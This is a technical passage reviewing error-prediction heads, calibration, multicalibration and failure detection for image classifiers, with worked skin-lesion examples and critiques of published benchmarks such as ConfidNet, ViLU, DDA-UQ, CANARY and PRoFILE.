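For errors of this kind, predicting the loss has an advantage over measuring how much plausible models disagree. Lahlou and colleagues illustrate this with a Gaussian process, a model that outputs a standard deviation with each prediction. They fitted it to points at both ends of an interval, and in the gap between them the true curve ran well outside the band of predicted uncertainty. When they added five more points, the standard deviation fell to almost zero everywhere. An error predictor trained on the Gaussian process's mistakes gave more reasonable estimates, because it could learn that the predicted uncertainty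 was too low.

### What the ranking loss trains

The ranking loss discards the scale of the losses, as Yoo and Kweon intended, so the head might output 1.8 or −40 for the ambiguous lesion. Only the order remains, and with noisy labels even that can differ from the order of expected losses.

Suppose a second lesion is of a type that is always a nevus, but the classifier gives nevus a probability of only 70%. Its loss is always 0.357, less than half the expected loss of the ambiguous lesion, so the head should score the ambiguous lesion higher. But the ranking loss compares the losses that occur in each case. In 70% of cases the ambiguous lesion is a nevus and has a loss of 0.105, which is lower than 0.357. It has the larger loss in only the other 30%.

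With a margin of 1, scoring the ambiguous lesion 1 point above the other gives an average penalty of 0.7 × 2, or 1.4. Scoring it 1 point below gives 0.3 × 2, or 0.6, so training pushes the head towards the wrong order for this pair. The ranking loss rewards the head for identifying which loss is usually larger, and a rare mistake with a very large loss counts no more than one with a small loss. Squared error avoids this problem because it pushes each prediction towards the average loss. The difference matters most when labels are noisy and some mistakes are very confident, as is broadly true for skin lesions.

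### "Well-calibrated" estimates in the dermatology study

Narayanaswamy and colleagues say in their skin-lesion paper that their method produces "well-calibrated uncertainties". They argue that existing estimates of epistemic uncertainty are poorly calibrated in practice, and that correcting a classifier's probabilities after training depends heavily on the choice of validation data. They say a loss estimator avoids both problems by predicting the generalisation error directly, which makes it "inherently" calibrated.

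The head was trained with the ranking loss, which doesn't make images with a predicted loss of 0.5 have an average loss of 0.5. The argument would make sense for a head that learned to match the size of the loss.

Their measurements don't test whether the head's output is calibrated in the ordinary sense. They report the classifier's accuracy, ODIN's success at detecting unfamiliar images, and learning curves in which the head's ranking objective generalises to validation images. Those curves are evidence about the order of the predicted losses. They don't compare predicted losses with observed ones or report a calibration error for the classifier's probabilities. At one point they call a model well-calibrated "to detect OOD samples", which suggests a looser use of the word, and the ODIN results support that use for the classifier. The head's calibration could be tested, and probably corrected,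 with the same kind of validation set that they hoped to avoid relying on.

### Turning scores into expected losses

The simplest correction is binning. A clinic runs the classifier and the head on held-out lesions with known diagnoses, groups the lesions by the head's score, and computes the average loss and error rate in each group. The table shows invented results for 1,000 lesions.

| Head's score | Lesions | Wrong answers | Error rate | Average loss |
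| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Below −1 | 400 | 8 | 2% | 0.07 |
| −1 to 0 | 300 | 21 | 7% | 0.21 |
| 0 to 1 | 200 | 32 | 16% | 0.43 |
| Above 1 | 100 | 30 | 30% | 0.765 |

The bottom group consists of 100 lesions like the one in the example, 70 nevi and 30 melanomas. A new lesion with a score of 1.8 falls into this group, so the clinic can give it an expected loss of 0.765 and a 30% chance of a wrong answer. Both numbers are rough, since with 100 lesions the standard error is about 0.10 for the average loss and 4.6 percentage points for the error rate. Narrower groups would separate scores more finely, but each would hold fewer lesions and give a noisier average.

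Isotonic regression doesn't require choosing the groups in advance. Among curves that never fall as the score rises, it finds the one that fits the held-out losses with the smallest squared error. Suppose six lesions, sorted from the lowest score to the highest, have losses of 0.05, 0.30, 0.10, 0.40, 2.30 and 0.90. The second and third losses are out of order, so the method replaces both with their average, 0.20. The last two are also out of order, and both become 1.60. The fitted values are then 0.05, 0.20, 0.20, 0.40, 1.60 and 1.60. To estimate error probabilities instead, the clinic would replace each loss with 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one.

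Neither method can fix confidence scores that rank answers in the wrong order. Rabanser and Papernot (2025) analyse this problem in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* for selective classifiers, which decline to answer when a confidence score is too low. They compare these classifiers with an ideal score that ranks every correct answer above every wrong one. If a classifier is right on 80% of images and has to answer 90% of them, the ideal score would give an accuracy of 80/90, or 88.9%, on the images it answers. If a correction preserves the order of the scores, the classifier still accepts the same 90% of images, so the correction can't bring it closer to that ideal.

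Their experiments on CIFAR-100 support this. In three kinds of network, temperature scaling, which divides the classifier's raw scores by a constant chosen on validation data, greatly reduced the calibration error but barely changed the distance from the ideal. The scaling can reorder images slightly because softmax is not linear. Averaging five separately trained networks, which does reorder the images, reduced that distance most.

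Binning can even make selection worse, because it gives every lesion in a group the same value. If the clinic has time to recheck only 20 of the 100 lesions in the bottom group, it can't use their shared value of 0.765 to choose among them. Isotonic regression also produces ties, though usually fewer. The clinic should therefore use the raw score to decide which cases to check first, and the converted score when it needs to know how large the risk is.

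### Why the conversion can fail after a shift

The conversion from scores to losses holds for the population that supplied the held-out labels. Suppose the system moves to a specialist clinic where 60% of lesions that look like the example are melanomas, because other doctors have filtered out many harmless cases. For the same image, the classifier's output and the head's score don't change. The expected loss is now 0.4 × 0.1054 + 0.6 × 2.3026, or 1.42, but the table built from the held-out labels still gives 0.765.

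It can also fail when the relation between images and diagnoses stays fixed, because images with the same score can have different risks of error. Suppose half the lesion photographs with scores above 1 are sharp and have an error rate of 20%, and the other half are blurred and have an error rate of 40%, for an average of 30%. If a new camera makes 90% of the photographs in that group blurred, the average rises to 38%, even though the error rate for each kind is unchanged.

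New labels from the specialist clinic would correct the scale in both cases, but they would not restore the order, which can also get worse. Rabanser and Papernot found that classifiers fell further below the ideal as the corruption in CIFAR-10-C grew more severe, so confidence became less useful for separating right answers from wrong ones.

Some evidence suggests how to make a correction more robust before a shift occurs. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, trained 420 models on eight tasks with realistic shifts, such as new mammography scanners and different staining of tissue slides, and corrected the models' probabilities with several methods. For single models, the most effective step was adding photographs of textures, unrelated to any of the tasks, to the calibration data. About one texture for every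 ten ordinary validation images worked well. With this addition, plain temperature scaling did at least as well as a method designed for shifts.

The improvement often came with worse calibration on the original distribution, and for ensembles the textures often made calibration worse even on shifted data. Roschewitz and colleagues corrected classifier probabilities, not the outputs of error heads. The same method might work for an error head, but a texture has no correct diagnosis, so someone would first have to decide what loss to assign to it.

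### Calibration within groups

As with the sharp and blurred photographs, the classifier's own probabilities can be right on average even when they cover two groups with different error rates. Suppose the classifier gives nevus 90% for 300 lesions. One hundred are like the ambiguous example, with 70 nevi and 30 melanomas, and the other 200 are all nevi. Since 270 of the 300 are nevi, or 90%, the classifier is perfectly calibrated on them. Their average loss also matches the self-estimate of 0.325. But both numbers are wrong for every individual lesion, because the chance of nevus is 70% in the first group and 100% in the second.

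A better classifier would give the ambiguous lesions 70% and the others 100%. It would also be perfectly calibrated, with an average loss of 0.204. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) notes that calibration alone cannot distinguish between such predictors, although any reasonable loss can. The paper presents multicalibration as a stronger requirement, under which the probabilities must be right within many groups of inputs as well as overall.

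Let Y be 1 for a nevus and 0 for a melanoma, and let p(X) be the probability that the classifier gives to nevus. The multicalibration error is

MCE = max over c in C of | E[(Y − p(X)) · c(X)] |.

Each function c assigns inputs a weight between −1 and 1, and C is the set of functions to check. To check the ambiguous lesions, c can equal 1 for them and 0 for the rest. With these weights, the average is ⅓ × (0.7 − 0.9), or −0.067, so the multicalibration error is at least 0.067. The weights can depend on the classifier's output, the image or internal features, and a richer C makes the test stricter.

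### When can an error head beat the classifier's self-estimate?

Gollakota and colleagues prove that an error head can improve on the self-estimate if and only if the classifier has a multicalibration error. They measure the improvement by the advantage, the mean squared error of the self-estimate minus that of the head. In the group of 300 lesions, a head that outputs 0.765 for the ambiguous lesions and 0.105 for the clear ones reduces the mean squared error from 0.435 to 0.338, an advantage of 0.097. Most of the error remains because no one can tell from the images which of the ambiguous lesions are melanomas.

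For a collection F of possible heads, the theorem is

½ · (largest advantage in F) ≤ MCE ≤ √(largest advantage in F′).

F′ extends F slightly by adding mixtures of each head with the self-estimate. In the theorem, the weight functions in C come from the heads in F, so a richer set of heads means a stricter test of calibration.

The proof starts from a property of proper losses, which are losses whose expected value is lowest when the stated probabilities are the true ones. With two classes, every such loss has the form

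ℓ = H(p) + (Y − p) · H′(p),

where H(p) is the self-estimate and H′(p) its slope. For cross-entropy at p = 0.9, H is 0.325 and H′ is −2.197. A nevus then gives 0.325 − 0.1 × 2.197, or 0.105, and a melanoma gives 0.325 + 0.9 × 2.197, or 2.303, as before.

The formula shows that the self-estimate differs from the real loss by (Y − p) · H′(p), the error in the classifier's probability times a known factor. For the ambiguous lesions, this averages (0.7 − 0.9) × (−2.197), or 0.439, which is the gap between the real loss of 0.765 and the self-estimate of 0.325, up to rounding. Predicting the self-estimate's error is therefore the same task as finding where the probabilities are wrong.

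To get the left side of the theorem, take any head f and expand the squares in its advantage:

advantage = 2 E[(Y − p) · H′(p) · (f − H)] − E[(f − H)²].

The first expectation is a calibration error with weight c = H′(p) · (f − H), so it is at most MCE. The last term can only reduce the advantage, so the advantage is at most twice MCE.

For the right side, suppose the calibration error measured with one of these weights is α. Moving the self-estimate a fraction α of the way towards f gives a mixture with an advantage of 2α² − α² · E[(f − H)²]. If all predicted losses lie between 0 and 1, the expectation is at most 1, so the advantage is at least α². For example, a calibration error of 0.1 guarantees that some mixture has an advantage of at least 0.01.

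### What the theorem implies for error heads

If a DEP head is more accurate than the self-estimate, the classifier's features must contain information that its last layer has not fully used. One response is to keep the head, and another is to correct the classifier. If the corrected classifier gave the ambiguous lesion 70% and 30%, its self-estimate would be 0.611, which equals the expected loss, so a separate head would add nothing for that lesion.

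A head's failure to beat the self-estimate is weaker evidence that the classifier is sound. At p = 0.5, the slope H′ is zero, so calibration errors there don't affect the loss. For the rare melanoma in the earlier table, the classifier's 50% is badly wrong, but the loss and the self-estimate are both 0.693 whatever the diagnosis, so no error head can improve on the self-estimate.

The theorem applies to two-class problems where the loss has an upper limit. Cross-entropy has one only if the classifier's probabilities stay a fixed distance away from 0 and 1. The advantage also depends on the scale of the outputs. A ranking head whose outputs are all 100 too high could order every lesion correctly and still have a large negative advantage, so its scores need converting before the theorem can apply to them.

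### Testing the connection

Gollakota and colleagues tested the connection on datasets from the UCI repository, a public collection for machine learning. They report a robust positive correlation between a classifier's multicalibration error and how much a trained loss predictor could improve on the classifier's self-estimate. They trained their loss predictors with squared error, so the result is only weak evidence of how well a predictor trained with a ranking objective would find the same weaknesses.

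Rabanser and Papernot ran a similar test on images. They trained a ResNet-18 on 80% of the training data and used the other 20% to train a small network to predict whether the classifier's answer was wrong, based on the classifier's features. The self-estimate here is one minus the softmax confidence. For the ambiguous lesion, it would be 10%, while the true chance of a wrong answer is 30%.

On CIFAR-10, the loss predictor's advantage hardly changed during training. On CIFAR-100, it grew substantially for an ordinary classifier, with or without temperature scaling. It stayed near its starting value for an ensemble and for a classifier with self-adaptive training, which relabels uncertain examples as it learns. On a set of car photographs with 196 classes, the advantage grew even more for the ordinary classifier and changed little only for the ensemble. Rabanser and Papernot conclude that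 a loss predictor's advantage measures how badly the classifier's confidence ranks its answers.

That conclusion goes somewhat too far. The plots show the change in advantage since the first pass through the data, so a flat line doesn't prove that the advantage was zero. Squared error also depends on both the scale of the predictions and how they rank the images. If a classifier is always 99% confident but right only 80% of the time, a head that outputs 0.2 for every image has a clear advantage without ranking any image above another. The advantage also grew under temperature scaling, which corrects most overall overconfidence. This suggests that overconfidence wasn't the only cause.

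Rabanser and Papernot also offer a proof that the accuracy lost through bad ordering is at most the square root of twice the largest advantage, whatever share of images the classifier answers. But the proof divides by that share at one step and later drops the division, so the stated bound is tighter than the argument supports. For a classifier that answers only 10% of images, the missing factor is ten. So a small advantage is much less reassuring for a system that answers only its most confident cases.

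## Do error predictors beat the classifier's own confidence?

In independent tests on ordinary image classifiers, trained error predictors have found mistakes about as well as softmax confidence. A learned predictor for a vision-language model did much better on familiar images but lost its advantage on some shifted ones. None of these tests included DEP's jointly trained ranking head, so the evidence on DEP is indirect. The closest substitutes are heads trained jointly with squared error and heads added to an already trained classifier.

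### ConfidNet against softmax confidence

Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) point out in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* that a confidence method can change the classifier as well as score its answers, as in joint training. When that happens, a study that reports only the AUROC for finding mistakes tests each method on a different set of mistakes. They list a medical-imaging testbed, *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022), among the work that uses such ranking scores.

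Suppose two classifiers each label the same ten lesions. Classifier A makes two mistakes and gives them its two lowest confidence scores, so its AUROC is 100%. Classifier B makes one mistake and gives it the second-lowest score, so its AUROC is 89%. A has the higher AUROC, although B makes half as many mistakes.

The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) accounts for both. It is the average of the classifier's error rates when it answers only its most confident case, then its top two, and so on up to all ten. Both classifiers have an error rate of zero for the first eight steps and 1/9 at the ninth. At the tenth, A's error rate is 2/10 and B's is 1/10, so the averages are 0.031 for A and 0.021 for B. Lower is better, so B is better on this measure.

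Jaeger and colleagues used this measure to compare softmax confidence, MC-Dropout and ConfidNet, which trains its head on an already trained classifier. The table gives some of their results for convolutional networks, multiplied by 1,000. Each cell lists the results for softmax confidence, MC-Dropout and ConfidNet, in that order.

| Training data | Familiar images | Known classes, shifted images | New classes |
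| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| iWildCam (wildlife cameras) | 62.3 / 52.6 / 143 | 69.5 / 65.9 / 144 | 217 / 180 / 214 |
| CAMELYON (lymph-node slides) | 10.1 / 6.93 / 5.04 | 143 / 151 / 132 | not tested |
| BREEDS (broad groups of ImageNet classes) | 8.19 / 7.79 / 8.30 | 175 / 173 / 176 | not tested |
| CIFAR-100 | 70.2 / 67.0 / 72.7 | 289 / 269 / 290 | 312 / 311 / 321 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5.62 / 5.23 / 5.32 | 93.0 / 81.4 / 88.8 | 226 / 226 / 224 |

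The shifted images for the two CIFAR datasets are artificially corrupted. For the other three datasets, they come from subgroups missing from the training data, such as an unfamiliar breed of a known animal. The new classes for CIFAR-10 come from CIFAR-100, and vice versa.

ConfidNet had a lower AURC than plain softmax confidence in three of six tests on familiar images, two of six on shifted images of known classes, and five of eleven on new classes. Most of the differences were small, but ConfidNet failed badly on the wildlife photographs. Its clearest success was on the lymph-node slides, where results varied so much that Jaeger and colleagues averaged ten runs instead of the usual five. None of the published methods they tested beat the softmax baselines across the full range of shifts.

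Whether ConfidNet or MC-Dropout did better on the two CIFAR datasets depends on the measure. ConfidNet had a higher AUROC for finding mistakes on both, as Corbière and colleagues had originally reported. But MC-Dropout made the classifier more accurate, and it had a lower (better) AURC than ConfidNet on familiar images from both datasets.

Rounding may also have put softmax confidence at a disadvantage in some earlier comparisons. At the usual 32-bit precision, probabilities extremely close to 1 are rounded to exactly 1, so the most confident answers all tie. Jaeger and colleagues found such rounding in 82% of cases with a Vision Transformer on CIFAR-10. Switching to 64-bit precision raised the AUROC of softmax confidence for finding mistakes from 85.85% to 94.90%, so a rival score could have seemed nine points better because of rounding alone. The effect was marginal for the convolutional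 networks in their table.

### A loss head trained jointly

*Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* has the most relevant test of joint training. It trained a ResNet-50 and a loss-prediction head together on ImageNet, using squared error as the head's objective. It compared this method with others, including deep ensembles, MC-Dropout and two distance-based scores, and ran each method five times.

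For misclassification detection on familiar images, most methods had an AUROC within 0.014 of an ordinary classifier's. The paper names two groups of exceptions. Evidential methods, which predict a distribution over possible class probabilities, detected mistakes considerably better but made the classifier less accurate. The Mahalanobis score, which measures how far an image's features are from the centres of the training classes, did not separate right answers from wrong ones. The loss head is in neither group, so its AUROC was probably close to the ordinary classifier's.

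The paper also measured the classifiers' accuracy after excluding their least certain cases, averaged over all levels of coverage. Every method except the Mahalanobis score exceeded 0.91, and only a few beat the ordinary classifier. Neither a loss head nor an ensemble easily improves on an ordinary classifier here.

For OOD detection, half the test images were ordinary ImageNet photographs and half had corruptions of moderate severity. Methods differed much more in this test. The Mahalanobis score came first. DDU, another distance-based score, came last with an AUROC of 0.675. The loss head therefore scored at least 0.675, which is little evidence of how useful it would be as a detector.

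The Mahalanobis score succeeded because it was the only method that had trained on examples of the corruptions in the test, at the same severity. Its advantage disappeared when the severity went up by one level. DDU also measures how typical an image's features are, but it had no corrupted examples to learn from.

The benchmark's results under shift are more favourable to the scores. As the corruption in ImageNet-C increased, the classifier's accuracy fell below 25%, but the AUROC for finding its mistakes stayed almost constant for every method except the Mahalanobis score. On CIFAR-10, the scores got worse as accuracy fell. The ranking of the methods also differed substantially between the two datasets on nine of thirteen tasks. The PRoFILE results come from CIFAR-10 and handwritten digits, so they may not hold on other datasets.

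### Why the best method depends on the task

The two tasks can differ greatly. In an invented example, a classifier labels 1,000 lesion photographs, 900 from a familiar camera and 100 from a new one.

| Camera | Right answers | Wrong answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Familiar | 810 | 90 |
| New | 80 | 20 |

Suppose a detector scores all 110 wrong answers above all 890 right ones, with random order within each group. It detects misclassifications perfectly, but its AUROC for detecting new-camera images is only 55%, because most of its high scores go to familiar images and most new-camera images get low scores. A detector that scores every new-camera image above every familiar one is perfect at OOD detection, but its AUROC for finding mistakes is also 55%.

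The conflict is much smaller if the 100 unfamiliar images show diseases that the classifier has no label for. Every answer on them is then wrong, so the perfect mistake detector has an AUROC of 95% for OOD detection. A test with new classes can therefore make the two tasks look nearly the same, even though a change of camera would show the difference between them.

Jaeger and colleagues found this pattern with the Mahalanobis score on a Vision Transformer. Its AURC was higher (worse) than that of softmax confidence in all twelve tests on familiar images and on shifted images of known classes. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, it scored 16.0 against 9.77. With new classes, it beat softmax confidence in at least seven of eleven tests. They left familiar images that the classifier got wrong out of the new-class tests because standard OOD evaluation would reward a method for trusting such images,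 and counting them as failures would have drawn attention away from the new classes.

In *Influence of Classification Task and Distribution Shift Type on OOD Detection*, Wong, Christensen and colleagues (2025) showed the same conflict in fetal ultrasound. Their main classifier identifies whether an image is a view of the abdomen, brain, femur or thorax. They tested eight uncertainty methods, including a loss-prediction head, a lightweight ensemble and two distance-based scores. They don't specify the head's objective or say whether its loss changed the classifier.

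They also attached all eight methods to classifiers trained for other tasks on the same 8,963 images, such as identifying the scanner model. For images from another hospital or from less advanced scanners in Africa, almost every method detected the shift best when attached to the scanner classifier. That classifier has to learn about noise and texture, which change with the equipment. For images from the original collection that showed other body parts, the methods worked best when attached to the view classifier.

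But the view classifier's own uncertainty was generally a better guide than the scanner classifier's to which views to leave unlabelled, giving higher accuracy on the images that were kept. Wong and colleagues conclude that detecting changes in the data and referring difficult cases to a doctor may require different scores. An error head attached to the diagnostic classifier is a natural choice for referrals, but it may be a poor way to detect a change of scanner.

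#### Reconstruction-based scores

Some methods are designed and tested only to detect unfamiliar inputs. In *Robust Uncertainty Estimation Under Distribution Shift via Difference Reconstruction*, Xu, Wang and Fan (2026) train decoders to rebuild a retinal photograph from the internal features of a glaucoma classifier. If the features don't contain enough information to rebuild the photograph, the photograph may be unlike the training images.

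A large reconstruction error can also have a harmless cause, because a classifier discards details that don't matter for its task. Blood vessels, for instance, are hard to rebuild even in familiar photographs. The method, DRUE, therefore uses two decoders, one applied to the output of the feature extractor's last block and the other to the output of the block before it. The score is the total absolute difference between the two rebuilt images. Details lost before the earlier block are missing from both images, so they have less effect on the score.

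The table gives the AUROC for separating the classifier's usual images from four other collections. No method in this test was an error head.

| Other collection | DRUE | MC-Dropout | Softmax entropy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PAPILA (retinal photographs) | 0.87 | 0.64 | 0.38 |
| ACRIMA (retinal photographs) | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.49 |
| HAM10000 (skin lesions) | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.88 |

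An AUROC of 0.38 means the classifier was usually more certain about PAPILA photographs than about those from its own collection. DRUE's advantage on PAPILA is large, but the two-decoder design may contribute little to it, since a single decoder reached 0.86. Xu and colleagues did not test whether photographs with high scores were more likely to be misdiagnosed. If the classifier diagnoses PAPILA photographs accurately, DRUE would flag many correctly diagnosed patients for review.

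### ViLU and predictors that adapt

ViLU is a recent error predictor for vision-language models such as CLIP. CLIP classifies an image by comparing it with short descriptions, such as "a photo of a lynx", and needs no training on those classes. ViLU leaves CLIP unchanged and trains a small network that uses CLIP's embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent an image or a text) to predict whether CLIP misclassified the image.

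In *Dynamic Distribution-Aware Uncertainty Tracking in Vision-Language Representation Learning*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue that such a network learns which training images CLIP gets wrong and then applies the same rule everywhere. In their example, ViLU works well on photographs of lynxes but gives cartoon lynxes high error scores, whether or not CLIP recognises them. CLIP is more accurate on ImageNet-R, a collection of drawings, sculptures and other renditions (74.3%), than on ImageNet itself (66.7%). An alarm based on ViLU's average score could therefore go off on ImageNet-R even though CLIP is more accurate there.

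Their method, DDA-UQ, also trains an error head on a frozen CLIP, but gives it information about the current data. It represents each class as a Gaussian cloud of embeddings, with its own centre and a shape common to all classes. From this model, it computes two quantities for an image x:

E_density = −log P(x)

E_ambiguity = −Σ P(c | x) log P(c | x), summed over the classes c

The density term is high when few images have similar embeddings, and the ambiguity term is high when several class clouds overlap at that point. A cartoon lynx might have a high density term, because cartoons are rare in the training data, but a low ambiguity term, because it is much closer to the lynx cloud than to any other. The two terms rescale and shift the image features before the head computes its score.

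After deployment, the head's weights stay fixed, but the class clouds move as new images arrive. If cartoons become common, they stop looking unusual, and the head's inputs for them change. The new images have no labels, so each one updates the clouds using the class the model predicts for it. Repeated wrong predictions could therefore move a cloud in the wrong direction.

The table gives the AUROC, in per cent, for finding CLIP's mistakes. MCM is CLIP's softmax confidence. DOTA is a separate method for adapting to unlabelled test data. The first three columns use predictors trained on ImageNet, and the last uses predictors trained on CIFAR-10.

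| Method | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-C | CIFAR-10-C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MCM | 80.8 | 78.3 | 72.1 | 83.8 |
| ViLU | 89.5 | 78.2 | 73.4 | 95.0 |
| ViLU with DOTA | 91.8 | 84.1 | 80.5 | not given |
| DDA-UQ, whole test set at once | 91.2 | 88.9 | 84.7 | 96.1 |
| DDA-UQ, one image at a time | 92.4 | 90.5 | 86.3 | 97.2 |

ViLU beat softmax confidence by 8.7 points on ImageNet, a far larger gain than any error predictor made in the benchmarks of ordinary classifiers. On ImageNet-R the gain vanished, and temperature-scaled softmax confidence, at 83.9%, did better than ViLU. But ViLU still led by 11.2 points on CIFAR-10-C, so a fixed predictor doesn't always fail under shift.

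DDA-UQ performed best on all four datasets, but it was still unreliable on the hardest, ImageNet-C. At the threshold that caught 95% of mistakes there, it also flagged 58.9% of correct answers, compared with 86.3% for ViLU and 81.6% for MCM.

Zhou and colleagues made all these measurements themselves, including those for ViLU, and the results don't isolate the effect of adapting. Both versions of DDA-UQ use statistics from the shifted test data, so the results don't show how the same head would do with the class clouds fixed after training. The closest test used Caltech101, a set of everyday photographs without a deliberate shift. In that test, adding the two kinds of evidence raised the AUROC from 88.1% to 92.8%, while updating the clouds added only 0.5 points, from 94.7% to 95.2%.

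In the paper, the ImageNet-C scores for two baselines, temperature-scaled MCM and Rel-U, exactly repeat their ImageNet scores, which looks like a copying error. The paper also claims that DDA-UQ beats ViLU at OOD detection, by 1.3 points on one dataset, but the table of OOD results doesn't include ViLU, and 1.3 points is DDA-UQ's margin over a different method, Barrier.

### Adding to softmax confidence

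A second score can supplement softmax confidence with information it lacks. In *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, Shin and Kim (2026) note that softmax confidence reduces all of a classifier's features to one number. For a Vision Transformer with 768 features, a small change to the features affects that number along only one direction. Changes at right angles to that direction leave the confidence almost the same, even if they make the image look strange.

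Their method, CANARY, measures some of that variation without training a head:

1. It takes the features just before the classifier's last layer and removes the 512 directions in which they vary most. The remainder is the residual.
2. It finds training images that the classifier correctly assigned to the class it now predicts, and measures the distance from the new residual to the 100th nearest of theirs.
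3. It converts the softmax confidence and the distance into percentiles, using correctly classified validation images as the reference.
4. It combines the two percentiles into one score.

The combined score is

S = w · ln(s_m) + (1 − w) · ln(s_r),

where s_m is the percentile for softmax confidence and s_r the one for the residual. Higher values mean that the answer is more likely to be right. The weight w comes from ordinary validation images and ranged from 0.70 to 0.95 across networks, so softmax confidence always counts most.

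For example, with w = 0.9, a lesion with s_m = 0.40 but an unusual residual (s_r = 0.02) gets S = −1.22. A lesion with lower confidence (s_m = 0.30) but an ordinary residual (s_r = 0.50) gets S = −1.15. CANARY therefore ranks the less confident answer as more trustworthy.

Shin and Kim tested five ImageNet classifiers under 77 shifts each: 15 kinds of corruption at five severities, plus ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that classifiers tend to misclassify. Their main measure was excess AURC, which subtracts the lowest AURC possible at the classifier's accuracy and so measures only the ranking. CANARY matched or improved on softmax confidence in 382 of the 385 cases. By AUROC, it did so in 379, and the largest loss was 0.0002.

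The table shows averages over the 77 shifts for three of the classifiers. Excess AURC is multiplied by 1,000, and lower is better.

| Classifier | Excess AURC, softmax confidence | Excess AURC, CANARY | AUROC, softmax confidence | AUROC, CANARY |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ViT-B/16 | 58.2 | 57.8 | 0.8537 | 0.8545 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 61.4 | 56.9 | 0.8531 | 0.8576 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 87.5 | 78.0 | 0.8318 | 0.8406 |

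These three gains are all below one percentage point of AUROC, so the count of 382 makes the improvement look larger than it is. The count includes ties, and a score that gives softmax confidence up to 95% of the weight will rarely do much worse than softmax confidence alone. Of the 385 cases, 375 are artificial corruptions. The largest gains came on the other ten, which are natural shifts.

CANARY helped more when the classifier's softmax confidence was worse at ranking its answers. Of two versions of ViT-B/16 that differed only in their final training, the one whose confidence ranked answers worse on ordinary validation images gained 0.42 percentage points of AUROC, and the other gained 0.08. A clinic could therefore use its own validation data to estimate whether CANARY is worth adding. CANARY takes only about 50 microseconds per image on a consumer graphics card.

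The experiments also help explain why OOD detectors are bad at finding mistakes. On ViT-B/16, the Mahalanobis score had an average AUROC of 0.42 under shift, worse than guessing, and a nearest-neighbour distance on the full features had 0.49. Such distances mostly reflect how well an image fits any of the classes, which softmax confidence already measures.

Shin and Kim's results suggest evaluating an error head by comparing softmax confidence alone with softmax confidence combined with the head. Their distance score, when used alone, improved by 5.6 percentage points when they compared the residual with the predicted class instead of with all training images. After they combined the score with softmax confidence, the benefit shrank to about 0.2 points, although it remained important on ImageNet-A. An error head that finds mistakes well on its own may likewise repeat information already in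 the softmax confidence. Shin and Kim compared CANARY with 19 other methods, but none was a trained error head, so their results don't show whether a head would add more than the residual does.

CANARY didn't have the highest AUROC in every test. On CIFAR-100 with a ResNet-18, it scored 0.796, against 0.792 for softmax confidence and 0.801 for fDBD, a score based on the distance to the classifier's decision boundaries. On the ImageNet classifiers, though, fDBD's AUROC was as much as 0.066 below that of softmax confidence. CANARY also can't detect a confident mistake on an image that looks typical of the wrong class. For example, a melanoma whose features match those of ordinary moles in every direction would have both a high softmax confidence and a typical residual.

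## What happens when predicted error guides explanations and generated images?

In monitoring and triage, an error head scores images as they arrive, but in PRoFILE and DISC it scores images that a program has altered to explain a classifier's answer. This is a harder test because an altered image may be unlike anything the head saw in training. It is hardest when the program uses the head's output to choose the alterations. The search can then end at an image whose predicted loss is low only because the head underestimates it.

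### Ranking features by predicted loss

As described earlier, PRoFILE measures a feature's importance by hiding it, for example by setting it to zero, and recording the change in predicted loss. For feature *j* in an input *x*, the importance is

Δⱼ = ŝ(x without j) − ŝ(x).

Suppose the head outputs 0.4 for a lesion photograph, 1.9 when the program blacks out the lesion's border, and 0.5 when it blacks out a hair. The border then has an importance of 1.5 and the hair 0.1. PRoFILE uses only the order of these numbers, so it doesn't matter that a ranking head's scale is arbitrary.

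Thiagarajan and colleagues demonstrated the method on 8 × 8 pixel images of handwritten digits. Hiding the ten most important pixels of a 2 made the classifier label it a 9. For CIFAR-10 photographs, they scored superpixels, which are patches of neighbouring pixels with similar colours.

To compare explanation methods, they hid the features that each method ranked highest and measured how far the log-odds of the classifier's answer fell. The log-odds are ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability the classifier assigned to that answer. If p falls from 95% to 60%, the log-odds fall from 2.94 to 0.41, which gives a score of about 2.5. A higher score means the method found features that had more effect on the classifier's answer.

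The main baselines were LIME, SHAP and CXPlain. LIME alters an input many times and fits a simple linear model to the classifier's outputs. SHAP works similarly but weights the altered inputs so that each feature's score reflects its contribution across many combinations of features. CXPlain trains a separate network to predict how much hiding each feature would raise the real loss, and this network must be retrained if the way of hiding features changes. PRoFILE avoids this retraining but needs one pass through the head for each feature.

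PRoFILE scored higher than the other methods on the digits, four tabular datasets and CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 test used only 50 images because some of the other methods were slow. PRoFILE also scored highest on artificial data after Thiagarajan and colleagues changed the variances of the features or the correlations between them. On the corrupted photographs in CIFAR-10-C, it scored highest for every corruption shown except glass blur, where the scores were comparable. In the published examples, it highlighted the hull of a boat and the mouth of a dog under every corruption except glass blur.

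The experiments don't compare PRoFILE with the obvious alternative of hiding the same features and recording the fall in the classifier's own confidence. That method needs no loss-predicting head and is closer to what the test measures. Without this comparison, the results don't show that predicted loss is a better guide than softmax confidence. The two should differ most when the classifier is wrong. Hiding the feature that misled it should then lower the loss, so PRoFILE would give that feature a negative importance even though it was the main reason for the answer.

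### The trouble with masked inputs

A photograph with a black patch is also out of distribution. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, argue that a classifier's response to such inputs depends partly on accidents such as its random starting weights, because it had no similar training data to learn from. People expect an explanation to reflect what the classifier learned, so an explanation shaped by these accidents is misleading. The problem also affects how explanations are scored. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites work by Hooker and colleagues showing that an explanation can look accurate in a masking test only because the classifier does badly on unnatural inputs.

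A head that responds to unfamiliar images could make this worse for PRoFILE. A black patch may look stranger on pale, healthy skin than on a dark mole, so the predicted loss could rise more when the program hides the skin, even though the skin has nothing to do with the diagnosis. The better the head is at detecting odd images, the more this could distort the ranking.

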